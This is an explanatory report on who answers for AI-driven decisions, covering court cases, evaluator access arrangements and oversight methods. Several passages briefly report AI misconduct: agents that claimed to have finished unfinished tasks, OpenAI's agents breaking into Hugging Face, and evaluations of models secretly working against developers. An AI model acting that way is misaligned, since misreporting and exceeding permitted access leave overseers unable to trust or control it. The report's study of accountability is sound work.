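Companies and governments have also tried to avoid liability by attributing a decision to the software, or to the people who use it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a bereaved passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It told him he could apply for one after booking, which the airline's policy didn't allow. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) recounts that Air Canada told a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements.

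The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to compensate the passenger. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The passenger had to show what the chatbot had told him and that he had relied on it, but not why it had produced the wrong answer.

A much larger case arose from the US government's cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants in April 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, wanted to cancel grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of its employees, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of more than 1,100 grants and asked about each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of plastics in American cities. It also answered yes for a series of discussions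 about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project with veterans in West Texas.

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers and one-line reasons into the lists of grants to cancel. The agency's acting chairman, who didn't know that the reasons came from ChatGPT, asked DOGE to spare grants when the stated reasons for cancelling them made no sense, but DOGE refused.

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The judge wrote that the government could not escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT" or treat its output as the act of an independent actor, because officials had made ChatGPT's classifications the government's own by adopting them.

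Nobody had to find out how ChatGPT reached its answers, because the constitutional injury was using them to decide who lost a grant. The evidence was also unusually clear. When lawyers asked Fox about a documentary on a massacre of Black Americans, Fox agreed with ChatGPT's answer that the film counted as DEI, because it focused on one race. A court would have more difficulty if an official had seen only a yes or no from the system and later claimed to have decided for other reasons.

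Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, offers the opposite excuse from Air Canada's. It maintains that its software only evaluates people and that employers decide. Montgomery argues that both accounts serve to place the decision outside the organisation's control.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. He and other applicants are suing Workday, alleging that its software disadvantages people who are Black, over 40 or disabled, for instance by treating medical leave as a warning sign. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court has accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they may have delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates.

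On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law go ahead as well. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims. These rulings decide only which claims can proceed. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates, although Hilbert cites the case as one in which a court held a company liable.

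For many of their claims, the applicants have to show that the software disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, which takes data on many applicants. That data has been hard to get. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data Disclosure* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that on 29 May a magistrate judge let Workday withhold the data from its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also found that Workday didn't control the applicant data its customers held. Meanwhile, some of the outside organisations from which the applicants had demanded data told them to get it from Workday.

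Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias tests so that the results stay confidential. This makes sense for a defendant, but it keeps some of the best evidence from the people a biased model would harm. Under the EU's product liability rules, if a manufacturer disobeyed an order to disclose test results, a court would presume that its product was defective. But those rules also protect confidential legal advice, and they don't cover lost jobs.

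### Whether people can deceive an automated system

Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, wanted a court to treat its system's response to false information as SKAT's own response. Between 2012 and 2015, traders sent SKAT 4,170 claims for refunds of dividend tax. SKAT paid out about £1.4 billion and later sued for fraud in England, according to the law firm Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026). To win, SKAT had to prove that the traders had dishonestly made false statements and that it had relied on those statements.

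SKAT's largely automated system paid any claim that arrived in the correct form. An employee processed the claims, but the job didn't involve considering whether they were true, so no person had relied on them. English law also recognises "systemic reliance", which applies when people designed a computer system on the assumption that whoever supplied the information was telling the truth. SKAT offered no evidence that anyone had designed its system that way.

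The court concluded in 2025 that the traders had exploited the system without deceiving anyone. It blamed the losses on SKAT's controls, which it called "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". The Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027.

Under this approach, a court looks for a person who considered the statement, or for evidence of what the designers assumed, so it does not have to decide what a machine believed. This is consistent with the Air Canada and DOGE cases, in which people, not software, had to meet the legal standard.

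Dechert warns that organisations using opaque systems will struggle to prove reliance if they can't explain how those systems work. This is a real risk for an organisation that kept no design records, but one that did may still be able to prove reliance even if nobody can interpret the model's parameters. Suppose another bakery inflates its takings, gets a score of 0.15 from the bank's model and then defaults. The bank can use its application form and credit policy to show that it designed the process to depend on true figures. It can then rerun the file with the correct takings. If the score rises to 0.35, well above the cutoff of 0.20, the bank has good evidence that the lie changed the outcome, even though nobody can explain either score.

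### Dividing responsibility by intention

When several companies contribute to a harm, someone has to decide how much each one owes. Hilbert, who has given expert evidence in lawsuits about social media algorithms and AI, proposes tracing human intentions through the life of a system. People must choose what a model should optimise before they can train it. They then choose its training data, decide where to use it and with what safeguards, give it instructions, and monitor it or fail to.

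At each stage, Hilbert would have courts ask whether they can attribute an intention to the party, whether its choices caused the harm and that kind of harm was foreseeable, and what share it should bear. The more specifically a party intended an output, or the more it knew or should have known about the risk, the more responsible it is.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die. A manufacturer that puts the same number on every side intends each result. One that makes a fair die doesn't intend any particular roll, but it knows that people who roll often enough will eventually get five sixes in a row. Likewise, a developer affects how often a chatbot will produce dangerous words, even though it doesn't choose the words themselves.

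To see how the method works with several suppliers, suppose three companies made the van that hit the cyclist.

| Supplier | Its choice | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Vision company | Trained a model to recognise clear roads, mostly on recordings from fine days | That the model was weak in fog, which it told its customers |
| Driving-software company | Made the van speed up whenever the model reported a clear road | What the vision company had told it |
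| Van manufacturer | Sold the van for use in all weathers after testing it only on fine days | That couriers would use it in fog |

Attribution is easy here because each company made its choice deliberately. If engineers reran the drive in a simulator, they might find that changing any one of the three choices would have prevented the crash. Each choice would then be a cause, but this would give no reason to treat one as more of a cause than another.

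That leaves foreseeability. The manufacturer made the most specific decision about fog, since it promised that the van could cope with it. The driving-software company knew about the weakness and let the van speed up anyway. The vision company at least gave a warning. One judge might assign 50% of the loss to the manufacturer, 35% to the driving-software company and 15% to the vision company. Another might reasonably give the driving-software company the largest share, and Hilbert's method provides no way to decide between them.

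Hilbert acknowledges that courts divide fault by a rule instead of measuring it, and says legislators should fill the gap in how fault is divided among several suppliers. One model is US law on cleaning up toxic waste, which requires each contributor to pay its share. A contributor that thinks its share should be smaller has to prove it.

The rule about whom she can sue matters more to the cyclist than how liability is divided among the companies. If all three companies are liable under the EU directive, she can claim the full 60,000 euros from any of them. If the van manufacturer paid, it could seek 21,000 euros from the driving-software company and 9,000 from the vision company, provided national law used the first judge's shares. But if the vision company were a small firm and the manufacturer had agreed by contract not to pursue it, the manufacturer would bear that 9,000 itself. If each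 company instead owed the cyclist only its own share, and the driving-software company went bankrupt, she would lose 21,000 euros.

Intention is also less useful for deciding liability than Hilbert suggests. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that people intend the means they take to their chosen ends. That fits a company that makes a chatbot emotionally intimate to keep people using it. But the van's speeding into fog was a side effect that none of its suppliers used as a means to anything. Asking whether they chose the system's objective intentionally doesn't help either, because careful and reckless companies both do. It is more useful to ask whether the suppliers should have foreseen and prevented the speeding, as courts already do in negligence cases.

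Hilbert's list of stages is more useful for finding defendants and evidence. It would lead the cyclist's lawyer to ask what the driving software rewarded, as well as who sold the van. But Hilbert's view that a clear warning could shift responsibility to the user conflicts with the European approach, under which a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing its possible side effects.

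### Making the system a legal person

A more radical way to avoid dividing liability is to hold the system itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

A legal person doesn't need a mind. Companies own property, sign contracts and pay damages, and the law could let a van do the same. It could require the van to hold a fund built from a small fee on each delivery. The cyclist would then have one defendant able to pay her, and wouldn't need to find out which supplier had made which choice. The idea is most attractive when nobody can find an owner, as with a program that keeps running on rented servers after the person who started it has disappeared.

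The main objection is that owners could use such a status to shield themselves from liability. If the courier company had put only 10,000 euros into the van's fund, the cyclist could win 60,000 euros in court and collect only 10,000, while the company kept its profits. Lawmakers could require a larger fund or insurance, but they can already require either from the owner. Losing the fund also would not make the van drive more carefully. Someone would have to change its software, and that person's employer needs a reason to pay for the work.

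A fund can also compensate victims without anyone creating a new legal person. In Hilbert's example, the United States taxes every dose of certain vaccines to compensate people who may have been injured by them. About 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. The EU directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for victims when nobody liable can pay, and it already gives most victims a single company to sue. Even the program without an owner could compensate people only if someone had set money aside before it caused harm.

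Pope Leo XIV made a moral version of the objection on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists, according to Catholic World News, that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. In the Air Canada case, for example, the airline's argument might have succeeded if the chatbot had been a legal person, and the passenger would then have had to recover his money from the chatbot.

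Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have passed laws against granting personhood to artificial intelligence. These laws prevent a company from shifting liability onto the AI system itself, but the courier company could still put its vans into a subsidiary with few assets, which would be an ordinary legal person. To protect the cyclist, lawmakers would have to require adequate insurance before any driverless van went on the road.

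## Records, audits and named overseers

Insurance would pay the cyclist, but it would not help anyone find out what the van did in the fog. Engineers could work that out from a recording of what the sensors picked up and how the software responded, even if they could not say why it responded that way. An organisation can also let outsiders test its system, or name a person who has to answer for it. All three make some account possible when the system can't explain itself.

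### Flight recorders for machines

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and other autonomous systems should carry a flight recorder like an aircraft's. It would continuously store sensor readings and the relevant parts of the machine's internal state, so investigators could find out how an accident happened.

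Such data helped explain a fatal accident in March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. The investigators also found that the system wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

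Uber could therefore be asked why it had designed the software that way, and it had specific faults to fix. The data did not show why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, but the investigators could find the design faults without knowing that.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Legislators have postponed these and other duties to December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Legal disputes can last much longer than six months, as CK's did when she spent years contesting a decision about her phone contract.

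### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with an AI agent, a language model that can use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. The agent reads the bakery's application, looks up its revenue, checks the credit policy and recommends refusal. An employee approves the recommendation. When the owner complains, an investigator needs the following records.

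| Record | Entry for the bakery | Who holds it in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The owner's application, and the text that actually reached the model | Bank; software supplier |
| Model version and settings | The exact version in use that morning | Model provider |
| Instructions | The agent's standing instructions, as worded that day | Software supplier |
| Documents retrieved | Two pages of the bank's credit policy | Software supplier |
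| Tools used | A request to the accounting service, and the four quarters of takings it returned | Software supplier |
| Output and later processing | "Refuse", which another program turned into a standard letter | Software supplier |
| Human approval | The employee's name, what was on the screen, and approval after nine seconds | Bank |

The investigator first compares what the owner sent with what the model received. The owner had written a full page about her business, but the agent passed on only the first 500 characters, which left out the roadworks, the point that mattered most to her.

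Next, the investigator reruns the same version with the same settings, testing each text 20 times because language models can give different answers to the same input. The model refuses the loan 19 times with the shortened text but only four times with the full text, so the missing text very probably changed the outcome. The approval record shows that the employee had seen only a two-line summary, which didn't mention the roadworks either.

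The bank now has to explain who set the 500-character limit, whether anyone tested it, and why employees see so little. It can answer these questions without knowing how the model weighs roadworks against takings. But the log doesn't show why the model still refused four times, or whether the bank should lend to her.

Any reasoning the agent wrote down is a self-explanation and may be unfaithful. The log should record what each tool returned as well as what the agent reported. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of working agents in which some reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

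Many organisations could not carry out this reconstruction. In the November 2026 analysis *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot warns that the organisation with a legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing. Several suppliers may each hold part of the evidence, and a provider may have replaced the model by the time someone complains.

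A partial log can be worse than an obvious gap. If the bank had stored only the owner's application and the refusal, it might have told her in good faith that the agent had considered the roadworks. The AI Act's duty covers only logs that a deployer controls, so the bank might comply and still be unable to reconstruct the decision. Before buying the system, it would need a contract requiring its suppliers to keep the records, hand them over and keep old versions available.

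Chaturvedi and colleagues find that ordinary logging is well established but that no standard format exists for recording how an individual output was produced. They also warn that documentation, the cheapest safeguard, is the easiest to mistake for accountability. For example, the bank could keep a perfect log for years without anyone reading it.

### Letting outsiders in

Outside auditors could read the bank's logs and run their own tests. They could submit pairs of files that differ only in postcode, check whether refusal letters match the results of rerunning the files, and count how often employees overrule the agent. These tests do not require understanding the model, and they would show how the bank treats applicants in general. However, an auditor who did not pick the bakery's file would never learn about the missing paragraph.

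Such an audit depends on what the organisation lets the auditors see and publish. AI companies began testing new arrangements for this in autumn 2026, after agreeing to outside evaluation in a White House accord. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to its evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company says it did this because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious people or competitors.

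According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those with the lowest level of access need the company's approval to publish.

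METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

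OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, whose tasks differ widely. The table includes METR's work at Anthropic for comparison.

| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo can interview |
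| METR at OpenAI | Assess the behaviour and monitoring of models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse the inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

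In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it is offering assessors source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on their task. This is far more than outsiders usually see, but critics compare it with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

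The limits on interviews also affect what assessors can publish. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish an important claim from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal. This requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but it may also prevent Apollo from publishing a problem that an employee knows about but that left no written record.

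Outside investigators can be given more material than they can review themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

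Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but lacks the examiners' power. A bank can't choose its examiners, and the authority they work for can order it to change. METR can question Anthropic and judge its answers, which covers most of what Bovens asks of a forum, but any consequences have to come from governments, customers or public opinion. Anthropic also controls the redactions, whereas under the GDPR a court or data protection authority decides how much a company may withhold as a trade secret.

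Anthropic accepts that outside evaluation doesn't replace its own responsibility. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators as making the company's accountability "more verifiable", and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation. Funding matters because an evaluator that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to judge that company leniently.

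### The overseer as crumple zone

The Uber car had a human overseer, a safety driver who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The safety board had named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little to counter the complacency that sets in when an automated system usually works reliably.

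The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in such a position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human overseer may absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) traces the problem to giving people responsibility without enough control. The safety driver did have control and was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road and braked. But she bore the whole criminal penalty for a crash that Uber's decisions had helped cause.

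More conscientious overseers also miss mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were both right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% and 46% of the time, respectively, when it was wrong. Human review can still be useful, since it was part of the procedure that did well in the Swedish screening trial. But a hospital that treats its radiologists as an independent check will overestimate how many of the system's mistakes they catch.

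Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish substantive review, in which a person examines the evidence, from ceremonial sign-off. Review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads well. The bank employee who approved the refusal after nine seconds was only signing off. The bank could test whether this is typical by mixing files with known errors in with the real ones and counting how many its employees catch. If an employee never overrules the agent in a thousand files, either the agent is nearly perfect or the employee isn't reviewing its work.

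### Answering for instructions given in advance

AI agents make oversight even harder, because they may take dozens of small actions an hour. Baum and colleagues imagine a professor whose agent sorts her email, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every message, but if she looked only at weekly totals, she might not notice that it kept turning away the same student.

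They argue that she should do much of her overseeing before the agent acts, which they call anticipatory oversight. She writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may do without asking, what it should consider and when it must stop and consult her. Afterwards she reads through what it did and revises the agenda. When she finds the refused student, for example, she might realise that supervision matters more to her than the agenda reflected.

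If the student complains, the professor has to answer before anyone has decided whether she is to blame. She may have a justification, perhaps because urgent work had to come first. She may instead have an excuse, if the agenda was inadequate but she couldn't reasonably have known. She is open to blame only if she has neither. If her agenda was sound and the agent failed to follow it, the provider has to answer too.

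Baum and colleagues apply Kiener's strict answerability here, so the professor owes an answer even if she did everything right. David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody can respond to a harm they couldn't foresee. The reply is that she had an earlier opportunity, when she wrote the agenda and could have taken precautions against that kind of harm. This reply is more convincing for an agent's owner than for most people involved in an accident, since the owner chose to delegate the work and set the terms.

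The proposal also gives overseers some protection against becoming a crumple zone, because an overseer who writes the instructions has real control and owes an explanation rather than a penalty. But this protection is weaker in a large organisation. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's rules may dictate part of the agenda, and they leave cases with several overseers or an institution in charge for later work. If the bank named a loan officer as overseer, the officer might have to answer to the bakery owner for a 500-character limit that only the software supplier could change. The bank would do better to name someone who can change the agenda and stop the agent.

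They also warn of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation produces agendas and inspection reports without controlling anything. They conclude that people should not yet use an agent that can't be overseen properly. Many agents now in use would probably fail this demanding standard.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The hardest test of all three methods comes when the organisation holding the evidence has strong reasons to keep it secret. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.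 The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault.

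Chaturvedi and colleagues divide accountability into five dimensions, and argue that an organisation can satisfy one or two of them and still be unaccountable.

| Dimension | Question it raises | Method that helps most | Position on Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and justification | Can those involved explain and justify their decisions? | Records | Findings not released by 26 November |
| Oversight | Can people really review and overrule the system? | Named overseers, checked against records | Amodei says a human decides; reports blame over-reliance on AI |
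| Organisation | Do roles and procedures for raising problems work? | Audits | Reports of ignored warnings |
| Moral and professional duty | Do people still treat the decision as their own? | Named overseers | Depends on what the person who approved the strike knew and did |
| Enforcement and redress | Does anyone investigate, punish and make amends? | None of the three alone | Depends on what the Pentagon and other authorities do with the findings |

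Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers pay least attention to the last dimension. In Minab's case it may matter most to the families.

Records could settle much of what is in dispute. Investigators would need to know the date of the latest image of the building, who put it on the target list, what Maven showed about it, who received the warnings, who approved the strike, and what they had seen when they did. If Claude summarised or ranked anything, investigators would also need its version, instructions and output. If the main fault was an old image, its date would reveal that. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds or less. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because people may have worked on many targets at once or prepared them well beforehand. A log of approvals could show how long they spent.

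An audit would have helped most before the war. Testers could have given Maven buildings whose use had changed since the latest image and counted how often the system and its users noticed the change. Evaluators at Anthropic would have been poorly placed to do this. METR's access began months after the strike and excludes customer data, so METR probably couldn't find out what the military had asked Claude to do. Amodei's statement illustrates the division Piernot describes, since the company that knows most about the model didn't know how its customer had used it. For the same reason, outsiders will have little reason to believe Palantir's denial until they can compare it with the military's records.

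Amodei's remark that a human makes the final decision gives investigators someone to look for, but it doesn't establish whether that person could have known the building was a school. If that person saw an old image, had little time and never received the warnings, prosecuting only that officer would repeat the outcome of the Uber case. Baum and colleagues would also question whoever set the terms for the military's use of Maven, such as how recent an image had to be and which warnings had to stop a strike. Those people made their choices before the strike, and investigators can ask about them now, whatever Claude's role turns out to have been.
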